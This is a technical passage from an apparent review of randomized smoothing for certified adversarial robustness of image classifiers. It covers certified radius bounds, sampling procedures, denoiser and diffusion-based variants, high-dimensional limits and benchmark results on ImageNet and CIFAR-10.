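1. The noisy copies of x and of x' follow two Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and the divergence between them is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²).
2. Running a classifier on the copies cannot increase the divergence, so the two distributions of labels differ by no more than this.
3. For the leading label to change, the two distributions of labels must differ by at least −log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = (½(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)) is a kind of average of the two shares.

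The winner stays the same if the labels cannot differ enough to change it. The defender can choose whichever α gives the largest radius.

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 65.6 per cent of test images against L2 changes of up to 0.14, with 80.5 per cent accuracy on clean images. The best rival method, which uses linear programming to bound a network's output, certified 58.7 per cent, with 68.8 per cent accuracy on clean images. Part of the gain came from training the network with a penalty for differences between its outputs on noisy and clean versions of an image.

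They also attacked their defence, averaging gradients over the noise as an adaptive attacker would, and found that accuracy stayed well above the guaranteed minimum. They suggested that the bound might be too pessimistic, or that stronger attacks might yet appear.

### The tight bound

Cohen and colleagues soon proved that the bound was indeed too pessimistic. Suppose that around x one label has a vote share of at least p_A, and that every other label has a share of at most p_B, which is no larger than p_A. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier g returns the leading label for every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

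R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. If there are only two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and two labels, the three bounds give the following radii:

| Share of the leading label | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
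|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

The values in the first column stop increasing because the privacy condition requires β to be at most 1, which limits the radius to 0.57σ however one-sided the vote is.

The radius also depends on the runner-up's share. If the leading label gets 60 per cent of the copies and a single other label gets the remaining 40 per cent, the radius is 0.25σ. If no other label gets more than 10 per cent, the radius is 0.77σ, three times as large.

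### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels and a fixed change δ of length r, which turns x into x'. The defender knows only that the base classifier gives the leading label a share p_A around x. Suppose an opponent can choose any base classifier consistent with that fact, and tries to make the leading label's share around x' as small as possible. If even this opponent cannot bring the share down to one half, the leading label must also win the vote at x' with the real network.

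The opponent has to choose which points in input space get the leading label. A point z contributes to the share around x according to the density of the noise there, and to the share around x' in the same way. The ratio of the two densities is

(density around x') / (density around x) = exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, since the two distributions are identical in every direction perpendicular to δ. It is lowest for points far from x on the side away from x'. Those points add much more to the total around x than to the total around x'. The opponent therefore gives the leading label to them first, then to points further along δ, until the total around x reaches p_A. The region with this label ends at a flat surface perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.

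No other choice is better for the opponent. Any other region with the same share around x must swap some points behind the flat surface for points in front of it with equal weight around x. Every point in front has a higher ratio than every point behind, so the swap increases the leading label's share around x'. This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to decide which of two distributions a sample came from.

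The rest follows from the flat-boundary formula. Since x' is closer to the surface than x by r, the leading label's share there is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ),

which is more than one half as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With more than two labels, the opponent also places the runner-up's region as far as possible in the direction from x to x', beyond a second flat boundary. The runner-up's share of the noisy copies around x' can then rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ), which equals the top label's share when r = R.

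For example, suppose that σ = 0.5 and the true label has a share of 0.99 around the clean input. The certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. Inside it, the true label's share falls no faster than this:

| Distance from the clean input | Lowest possible share of the true label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |

### What the guarantee means for label recovery

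If the smoothed classifier g labels a clean input correctly, it is guaranteed to give the same label to every adversarial example within R of that input. Attacks such as OptMargin can still defeat g, but only with changes of length R or more.

The proof also fits the earlier finding that a vote cannot undo an attack across a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that, for a two-label linear classifier, R equals the distance from x to the decision boundary. An input that fools the base classifier has crossed that boundary, so it always lies outside the radius. In a deep network, part of the boundary may bulge towards x while most noisy copies keep the true label. An attack well within the radius can then fool the base classifier, but the vote is certain to undo it.

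The bound is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares p_A and p_B alone. If the two shares add up to no more than one, then for any change to the input longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same shares for which that change alters the result of the vote. A particular network may still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees.

They construct an extreme case on the number line, a one-dimensional version of the old picture of an adversarial pocket. A base classifier gives the wrong label to an interval around zero and the right label everywhere else, and the noise level is 1. Suppose the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.64. At zero, 48 per cent of noisy copies land inside it and 52 per cent outside, so the vote is right, but the formula certifies a radius of only 0.05. The interval captures the most noise at zero, so the right label's share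 is higher everywhere else, and the vote is right on the whole line, far beyond the certified radius.

In practice, a defender does not know whether an incoming image is clean, but the theorem applies to any input, so the defender can still compute a radius around it. If an attacked image has a radius larger than the attacker's change, its clean original must receive the same label. That label may still be wrong, but then the vote would have mislabelled the clean image too. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest two uses for such certificates. An application could act only on predictions with a large enough radius and pass the rest to a person, or a developer could compute the certified accuracy on test images as a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

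The guarantee covers L2 changes because Gaussian noise is spread equally in all directions. Other distances need different kinds of noise. Li and colleagues obtained a bound for L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) by using Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. This bound is also tight when there are two labels.

Their divergence-based approach has remained useful even though their L2 radius was not the largest possible. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe the Neyman–Pearson argument as the standard way to derive a certificate. They certify classifiers against attackers who tamper with both the training data and the test input, by voting over models trained on random, noisy subsets of the data. In this setting, the ratio of densities is too complicated to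 apply the Neyman–Pearson argument directly. They instead use a family of divergences that includes Rényi's, which lets them bound the effect of each source of randomness separately and then combine the results.

### Estimating the shares

In practice, the defender has to estimate the vote shares by sampling. Cohen and colleagues predict with the vote described earlier, which can abstain. The defender sets a maximum failure rate α, and the procedure returns a label other than g's with probability at most α.

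Certification requires more care, because it has to identify the leading label and put a reliable lower limit on its share. The procedure works as follows:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Draw a much larger number of fresh copies, 100,000 in their experiments, and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for the candidate's share, meaning a value that the true share exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. They set α at 0.001.
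4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

Using the same copies to pick the leading label and to estimate its share would bias the estimate, because a label that leads a sample partly by luck also has an inflated count in that sample. Drawing fresh copies for the estimate avoids this. For the runner-up's share, the procedure uses the whole remainder, as if a single rival had received it all. This weakens the guarantee only slightly, since Cohen and colleagues found that one rival usually takes most of the remaining copies.

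The certified radius depends heavily on the sample size. At σ = 0.5, if 99 out of 100 copies get the candidate label, the lower limit on the true share is about 0.911 and the certified radius is 0.67. If 99,000 out of 100,000 do, the limit is about 0.989 and the radius is 1.15, close to the 1.16 it would be if the true share were known to be 0.99.

Even when all n copies get the same label, the radius that can be guaranteed is limited, because a larger sample might have included a few copies with other labels. The lower limit on the label's probability is then α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 4.3σ. The true radius might be infinite, as it is for a classifier that gives every input the same label.

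The 0.1 per cent failure rate applies to the random sampling for a single certificate, and an attacker cannot increase it through the choice of input. But an attacker can exploit the option to abstain. In the example with a share of 0.99, a change of length 1.1 is inside the certified radius but may reduce the true label's share to 0.55. With 100 copies, a lead that small will usually make the prediction procedure abstain, so the defender gets no label instead of the correct one.

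### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues trained three copies of a standard 50-layer network, each on images with a different level of Gaussian noise. For each network's vote, they used the same noise level as in its training. Certifying each of the 500 test photographs took 110 seconds. The table gives certified accuracy at several L2 radii. At radius 0, this is the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy on clean images.

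| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The best-known result is that 49 per cent of the photographs were certified at radius 0.5, meaning that no L2 change smaller than 0.5 can make the smoothed classifier mislabel them. The test used only 500 photographs, so the figure for the full test set could be about four points higher or lower. The classifier got another 33 per cent wrong or abstained on them even without an attack. It classified the remaining 18 per cent correctly but with a smaller certified radius, and some of these may also be safe at 0.5.

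The zeros in the table come from the sampling limit of 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. They do not mean that attacks of those sizes would always succeed. More noise allows larger radii but reduces accuracy, so the best noise level depends on the size of attack the defender expects.

On CIFAR-10, the guarantee came with lower accuracy on clean images. Cao and Gong's original vote classified 90.1 per cent of them correctly but failed against attacks averaging 0.26 in L2 length. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier at σ = 0.25 classified only 77 per cent correctly, though it labelled 61 per cent of all test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25. The comparison is rough because the networks and noise distributions differ, but much of the change comes from using far more noise and training the network to classify noisy images.

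The formula for R does not contain the number of coordinates, but Cohen and colleagues argue that the certified radius can still grow with image size because larger images can withstand more noise. If an image has twice the width and height, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so the defender can double σ, and with it the certified radius, without losing accuracy. The L2 length of a fixed change to every pixel also doubles, so the guarantee still covers only the same change per pixel.

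### Why the base classifier must cope with noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier but is useful only if the true label wins clearly among the noisy copies of clean inputs. High accuracy on clean images does not ensure this. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) built a classifier that illustrates this. They started with a CIFAR-10 network and a separate model that estimates how probable an image is, given the training data. The network correctly classified 92.0 per cent of clean images, and 87.3 per cent after random changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel.

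Their constructed classifier uses the network's label if the image's probability is above a threshold and picks a random label otherwise. Only 175 of the 10,000 clean test images fell below the threshold, compared with 9,874 of the noisy ones. The classifier is therefore about 90.6 per cent accurate on clean images and 11.0 per cent accurate on noisy ones, barely better than guessing. A vote over its answers would be close to a ten-way tie, so the certification procedure would abstain.

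Nobody would build such a classifier for practical use, but Song and colleagues conclude from it that robustness to random noise depends on how a network happens to generalise, and that the data do not guarantee it. Ordinary networks do not generalise well enough at the noise levels smoothing needs, because the noisy copies lie far from any natural image and a network trained only on clean images has had no examples like them. Lecuyer and colleagues report near-zero certified accuracy when they trained without noise.

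Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was highest when the noise in training matched the noise in the vote, and that too little noise in training seemed to do more harm than too much. They also gave a theoretical reason for training on noisy images, which is that minimising the usual training loss on them approximately maximises a lower bound on the probability that noisy copies get the right label. That probability determines R.

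Gao and colleagues objected that training on noise also makes the wrong labels of adversarial examples more stable. Within the certified radius of a correctly labelled clean input, the true label provably wins the vote, so this cannot happen. Outside that radius, the theorem gives no protection and the objection still applies.

### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied the same relationship for the base classifier alone. If the decision boundary is flat and a share μ of the noisy copies of an image get a wrong label, the nearest wrongly labelled point is at a distance of

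−σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1 per cent at σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image at that noise level is 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far. On this account, a network that makes even occasional mistakes on very noisy images is likely to have adversarial examples close by.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1 per cent of copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary, including those for networks trained on noisy images. An adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

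With two labels, their predicted distance equals Cohen and colleagues' certified radius, because μ = 1 − p_A. The predicted distance estimates how far away the base classifier's nearest error is, while the certified radius is a distance within which the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change. Smoothing adds no robustness when the base classifier's nearest error is exactly at the predicted distance, but it helps on images where that error is closer.

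One of their ImageNet examples, a photograph of a panda, appears to be such a case. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and their attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at a distance of only 0.024, where the network labelled the image "indri", a kind of lemur. If at least 99 per cent of the noisy copies were still labelled "panda", the smoothed classifier would have a certified radius of at least 0.186, and the vote would certainly undo the indri attack.

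Ford and colleagues also show that if a share μ of the noisy copies of an image are misclassified, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the copies lie within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary is the best case for this result because it keeps errors as far from the typical copy as their share allows. It is the worst case for the smoothed classifier, because all the errors lie on one side and a single change to the image moves all the copies towards them.

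They recommend measuring accuracy in noise as a quick check on new defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences that adaptive attacks had already broken, including Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The check can miss a real improvement, as it did with an adversarially trained MNIST network that had become more robust to small changes without becoming more accurate in noise.

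Cohen and colleagues argue that smoothing turns the unsolved problem of adversarial robustness into the "comparably solved" one of ordinary supervised learning, here applied to noisy images. Ford and colleagues, however, trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, and it classified 99.9 per cent of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test images. An ordinary network classifies 95 per cent of clean test images correctly. The smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers show a similar loss even after voting. Their accuracy on clean images, which is the upper limit on their certified accuracy at any radius, falls from 83 per cent at σ = 0.12 to 47 per cent at σ = 1.

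## 2019–2026: Better base classifiers, limits in high dimension and the cost of sampling

The radius formula is already tight, so a defender who wants to certify more images at the same noise level needs a base classifier that labels more of the noisy copies correctly. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Later researchers got better results by attacking the vote during training or by removing most of the noise before classification.

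### Attacking the vote during training

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, applied adversarial training to the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. For this they needed a good attack on the vote. Theirs, SmoothAdv, differs in one detail from the usual attack that averages the loss over the noise. Let F_y(z) be the probability that the network gives the true label y for a noisy copy z. The two attacks choose a change δ to maximise different quantities:

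- the usual attack: E[−log F_y(x + δ + η)]
- SmoothAdv: −log E[F_y(x + δ + η)]

The position of the logarithm matters because an attacker can raise the first quantity, the average loss, by further lowering the true label's probability on copies that are already misclassified. Suppose that, out of four noisy copies, one change lowers this probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 on a single copy, and another lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 on two copies. The first raises the average loss by 1.15 and the second by only 0.20, so the usual attack would make the first change. But that change alters no votes, while the second flips two of the four if there are only two labels. Cohen and colleagues had found the usual attacks ineffective against their smoothed classifiers. SmoothAdv was weak with one noisy copy per step, but it kept improving up to about 128 copies.

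Salman and colleagues ran a short version of this attack on each training image, with one to eight noisy copies per step, and then trained the network to give the true label to noisy copies of the altered image. They left the certification procedure unchanged, so the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the attack found the worst possible change.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 43 to 58 per cent at radius 0.5 and from 22 to 38 per cent at radius 1.0. Extra unlabelled images raised the accuracy at radius 0.5 to 63 per cent. The certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy that Cohen and colleagues' classifiers kept under attack. It was important to attack the vote itself during training, because ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably smaller certified radii.

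These results are also relevant to Gao and colleagues' objection that training on noise stabilises wrong labels as well as right ones. SmoothAdv trains on noisy copies of altered images too, all labelled with the true class.

### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

Retraining is expensive, and the user of a commercial image service cannot retrain the service's network at all. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier f as it was and put a denoiser D in front of it, a network that tries to remove noise from an image. The vote becomes

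g(x) = argmax over c of Pr[f(D(x + η)) = c].

D followed by f is itself a base classifier, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies without change. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added from a known distribution. Earlier defences had tried to remove the attacker's alteration, until adaptive attacks broke them.

They first trained denoisers with the standard method, which minimises the squared difference between the denoised copy and the clean image. A small error in the image can still change the label, so they also trained denoisers to make f give the denoised copy the same label as the clean image. When they had no access to the inside of f, they trained with other networks as stand-ins.

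On ImageNet, an ordinary network without a denoiser had a certified accuracy of 4 per cent at radius 0.5. Adding a denoiser raised this to 31 per cent without access to the network's internals and 33 per cent with it. A network trained on noisy images reached 52 per cent, so the convenience of keeping the existing network meant losing about 20 percentage points. The denoising method also certified predictions from the image services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

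### Diffusion models as denoisers

Much better denoisers soon came from unrelated work on image generation. A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. It learns to do this by reconstructing training images with added Gaussian noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser in a vote, and its main results required no new training.

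The only adjustment is a change of scale. At step t, a diffusion model expects an input of the form √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise, where α_t is a known constant that falls as t increases. A noisy copy has the form x + σ · noise. The defender picks the step at which

(1 − α_t)/α_t = σ²

and multiplies the noisy copy by √α_t. At σ = 0.5, for example, α_t is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.89. The model then estimates the clean image in a single pass, and an ordinary classifier labels the estimate.

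The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. The clean accuracy is that of the smoothed classifier with the best result at radius 0.5.

| Base classifier | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images (2019) | 67% | 49% | 29% | 12% |
| Trained with SmoothAdv (2019) | 65% | 56% | 37% | 20% |
| Purpose-built denoiser (2020) | 60% | 33% | 6% | – |
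| Diffusion model as denoiser (2022) | 83% | 71% | 38% | 13% |

Part of the gain at radius 0.5 comes from the classifier rather than the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues used a classifier with 305 million parameters that gets 88.6 per cent of clean images right, far more than the networks in the other rows. They tested the classifier's contribution separately on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 55.7 per cent with a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and 63.0 per cent with one also trained on a larger collection. Training each classifier a little further on denoised images raised these figures to 63.8 and 65.5 per cent, so for the first classifier this step helped about as much as the extra data.

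A diffusion model normally takes hundreds of steps, but one step worked better here. The full process adds fresh noise at every step and makes the picture more realistic by filling in details that may belong to another class. One step gives a blurry picture that is usually faithful to the original. Carlini and colleagues suspect that even a single step adds false details when the noise is very heavy, which would explain the weak result at radius 3.0, where the best earlier method reached 23 per cent.

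Diffusion models also benefit from training at many noise levels. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 72 per cent of CIFAR-10 images denoised by a standard diffusion model, but only 60 per cent when the diffusion model had been trained at that noise level alone.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Denoised images still differ from the natural images the classifier trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reduces this mismatch by finding the hardest cases and training on them. It reports the best certified accuracy so far for diffusion-based smoothing.

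Other recent figures are hard to compare. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, put randomness inside a network whose layers cannot amplify changes by more than a fixed factor. At radius 0.5, they report accuracies of 56.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 55.6 per cent on ImageNet, both below the diffusion results. But their ImageNet radii may be on a different scale. The accuracies they list for Cohen and colleagues' classifiers at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are almost exactly what Cohen and colleagues obtained at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. If the same factor of two applies to their own method, its 55.6 per cent corresponds to radius 1.0, where the diffusion defence reached 54.3 per cent.

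UCAN, a method from 2025, has the highest CIFAR-10 figures from ordinary sampling in a 2026 comparison, with 78 per cent at radius 0.5 and 74 per cent at radius 1.0. It adds noise of different strengths to different coordinates, which stretches the protected region in some directions and squeezes it in others, so a single radius may not mean the same as it does for equal noise.

### What larger noise costs

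A better denoiser reduces the loss of accuracy from noise but does not remove it. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier got 82.8 per cent of clean images right at σ = 0.25, 77.1 per cent at 0.5 and 60.0 per cent at 1.0. Only σ = 1.0 gave any certificates at radius 2.0, where certified accuracy was 29.5 per cent. Protection at that radius therefore lowers clean accuracy by almost 23 points compared with σ = 0.25.

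The loss need not fall evenly across classes. Mohapatra and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that smoothing can shrink the regions of some classes, which lowers accuracy on those classes more than on others. This can happen even if the base classifier never makes a mistake, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let class A occupy the numbers between −1 and 1 and class B everything else. At a point t, the vote share of A is

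Φ((1 − t)/σ) − Φ((−1 − t)/σ),

and the smoothed classifier returns A wherever this exceeds one half:

| Noise level σ | Region the vote assigns to A |
|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | −1 to 1 |
| 1.0 | −0.93 to 0.93 |
| 1.4 | −0.48 to 0.48 |
| 1.5 | none |

At σ = 1.5, the vote misclassifies every member of A and correctly classifies every member of B. If B is much more common than A, overall accuracy stays high despite these errors.

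High dimension makes the problem worse for a class whose region is enclosed on all sides. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 10 in the space of CIFAR-10 images. A noisy copy of the image at its centre lies about 55σ away, so most copies fall outside the ball once σ exceeds 0.18. The ball is an extreme case, and real regions extend much further in some directions than in others. Training on noisy images can also widen a region that would otherwise shrink, but only by moving the boundary into another class's region.

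### Why the guarantee is weak for changes to every pixel

The guarantees so far cover changes up to a given L2 length. Many attacks instead limit the change to each pixel, which is an L∞ limit. If each of d coordinates changes by at most ε, the L2 length can be as large as ε√d, so a certified L2 radius of R guarantees an L∞ radius of only R/√d.

A standard ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates, and the square root of that is 388. A radius of 0.5 covers a change of 0.5/388 = 0.0013 to every coordinate, or 0.33 of a brightness step out of 255. Ordinary image files cannot store so small a change. Covering a change of one full step in every coordinate takes a radius of 1.52, and covering the 8 steps common in evaluations takes 12.2. With 100,000 copies, the procedure cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ, so a radius of 12.2 requires σ of at least 3.2, more than three times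 the difference between black and white.

Results are better for small images because √d is smaller, at 55 for CIFAR-10. On that dataset, the SmoothAdv networks had a certified accuracy of 68 per cent for changes of up to 2 steps. Their certified accuracy was 24 per cent at an L2 radius of 1.75, which also covers changes of up to 8 steps.

Three results from 2020 suggest that no other noise distribution would suit L∞ much better than Gaussian noise. They concern the Lp distance, the p-th root of the sum of |δ_i|ᵖ, for p greater than 2, with L∞ as the limiting case. For Gaussian noise, a certified L2 radius R converts to a certified Lp radius of R · d^(1/p − 1/2), which shrinks as the input dimension d grows.

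Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, make no assumption about the noise distribution. They require only that it guarantee a radius r for every possible base classifier. Let Δ be the gap between the scores of the leading label and the runner-up. They prove that, for 99 per cent of the coordinates, the mean square of the noise must be at least a constant times

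d^(1 − 2/p) · r² · (1 − Δ)/Δ².

For L∞ the first factor is d, so the typical size of the noise must grow with √d, as it does for a Gaussian. The last factor is 90 at a gap of 0.1 and 0.12 at a gap of 0.9, so the requirement is much stricter for close votes than for lopsided ones.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) bounds the radius instead of the noise, assuming the noise in each coordinate is drawn independently from the same distribution. It concludes that Gaussian noise gives essentially the best dependence on d, even for p greater than 2. Yang and colleagues found a similar limit in the same year for certificates that rely only on how often each label appears among the noisy copies.

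How much this matters depends on how much noise a large image can tolerate. Blum and colleagues argue that, because pixel values have a fixed range, the necessary noise will eventually obscure the image as the number of pixels grows. But Cohen and colleagues had already pointed out that an enlarged image tolerates more noise, so the guarantee per pixel stays the same if the extra pixels add no new detail. The guarantee gets worse when the classifier needs the fine detail.

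The results do not weaken the L2 guarantee, since the factor d^(1/p − 1/2) equals 1 at p = 2. They also apply only to methods that treat the base classifier as a black box, so a certificate that uses knowledge of the network's internals could do better. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) takes a different approach, adding noise in lower-dimensional spaces and combining the results into an L2 certificate for the full image.

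### Why a certificate needs so many copies

To certify a radius R, the defender has to show that the leading label's share is at least Φ(R/σ), so that other labels are correspondingly rare. At R = 3σ, they may appear on no more than one copy in 740. Ruling out a higher rate takes several times that many copies, even if every copy in the sample gets the same label. With a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the smallest possible sample is ln(0.001)/ln Φ(R/σ):

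| Radius | Copies needed if all agree |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |

A few dissenting copies raise these numbers further. Researchers therefore usually draw between 10,000 and 100,000 copies per image.

Better base classifiers also need more computation for each copy. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second on a data-centre GPU, so 100,000 copies took about two minutes. For ImageNet they report 1.5 seconds per image. If each copy takes that long, the 10,000 copies used for one certificate would take about four hours.

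### Replacing the noisy copies with a calculation

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to avoid running the network on noisy copies at all. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network once on the input, and compute how its internal features respond to a very small change in each coordinate.
2. Assume that this response stays linear across the whole reach of the noise. Together with an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights, this gives a bell-shaped distribution for the network's scores.
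3. Replace that distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the leading label comes out on top, and put the lower confidence limit into Cohen and colleagues' formula.

These samples take almost no computation. Certifying an ImageNet picture took 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5. Certification with a small CIFAR-10 network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691 on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer the size of a bank card.

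Lin and colleagues say that the method preserves the formal guarantee, but their argument does not establish this. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a lower limit on the label's share among real noisy copies, whereas the confidence limit in step 4 covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between that distribution and the one in step 2, provided that the scores vary little. This bound doesn't cover the error of the linear assumption, which they justify for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28.

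Their results show that the error can be large. They tested CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, where a radius of 0.5 requires a vote share of at least 84 per cent. The new method reported such a share for the true label on 81.1 per cent of images, but ordinary sampling with 100,000 real copies confirmed it on only 0.8 per cent. So for about four images in five, the method used a vote share that real copies did not support.

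The method estimates what the result of the vote would be if the network were linear around the input, but it does not guarantee the result of the actual vote. If the network is linear there and there are only two labels, voting cannot undo any attack.

### Allowing a small rate of false approvals

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explicitly weaken the guarantee. They replace most of the sampling with a proxy, a quick test that adds noise to the input once and approves the label if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold in advance by running the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled clean images. Only images that fail the full certificate can lead to a false approval, so the defender picks the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves noisy copies of those images.

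"Rarely" has to allow for an attacker who moves the input before the noise is added. To keep false approvals below 5 per cent within a radius r, the rate on clean images must be below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

At σ = 0.5, this is 2.7 per cent for r = 0.14, 0.4 per cent for r = 0.5 and 0.08 per cent for r = 0.75. The procedure always counts one extra false approval as a precaution, so the last rate would need about 1,200 calibration images, which is why the standard version has no results at r = 0.75. A version that samples more heavily during calibration reaches that radius.

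The guarantee is an average over future inputs, calibration sets and noise. At most 5 per cent of inputs will be approved by the proxy even though a change within r has altered their label. It differs from an ordinary certificate in several ways:

- It says nothing certain about any particular image, and the rate may be higher for some classes.
- The 5 per cent refers to all inputs. If the proxy approves 56 per cent of them, as it did on ImageNet at r = 0.14, up to 9 per cent of the approvals could be false.
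- The clean inputs must resemble the calibration images. An attacker who can choose which pictures to submit, and picks a kind that the proxy handles badly, falls outside the guarantee.

At r = 0.14, the full certificate used 2,000 copies per image and certified the correct label for 56.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures. The proxy approved the correct label for 48.5 per cent and used 51 copies, 50 of them for the vote on the label. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3 per cent. At r = 0.5, using the proxy instead of the full certificate reduced the share of correct and approved labels from 47.6 to 28.0 per cent. The defender can recover the lost approvals by running the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image, but this raises the average to 829 copies at r = 0.14. The guarantee still holds only on average.

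Networks with built-in limits on how much they can amplify a change in the input need no sampling and give a guarantee for each image. In a 2026 comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, the best of these networks certified 41.2 per cent of ImageNet pictures at about the same radius. The researchers recommend the proxy for jobs such as auditing large datasets, where an occasional false approval is tolerable.

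### When only some noisy copies count

A defender may want to discard some copies before the vote, because they break a rule that valid inputs obey or because the network is unsure about them. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the certificate. Suppose a filter discards nine copies out of ten, and one label gets 90 per cent of the rest. Then only 9 per cent of all copies were kept and given that label. The theorem limits how fast this 9 per cent can change as the input moves, but it doesn't limit the 90 per cent in the same way, because the share of copies that survive the filter changes too.

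Their simplest counterexample is on the number line, with σ = 1. The network confidently assigns label 0 below −1 and label 1 above 1, and the filter discards everything in between. At −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6 per cent of the surviving copies, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the vote changes at zero, 0.1 away. They also prove that, for any share between one half and one, some filter puts the boundary arbitrarily close to the input. The defender therefore cannot guarantee any radius from the shares among surviving copies without knowing more about the filter.

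The defender can still get a sound certificate without changing the vote by calculating each label's share of all copies, including the discarded ones, and using those shares in the formula. In the example with nine in ten copies discarded, if a single rival got the remaining votes, the two shares are 9 and 1 per cent and the radius is 0.49σ. Shares of only the surviving copies would have given 1.28σ. In the number-line example, the corrected radius is exactly 0.1.

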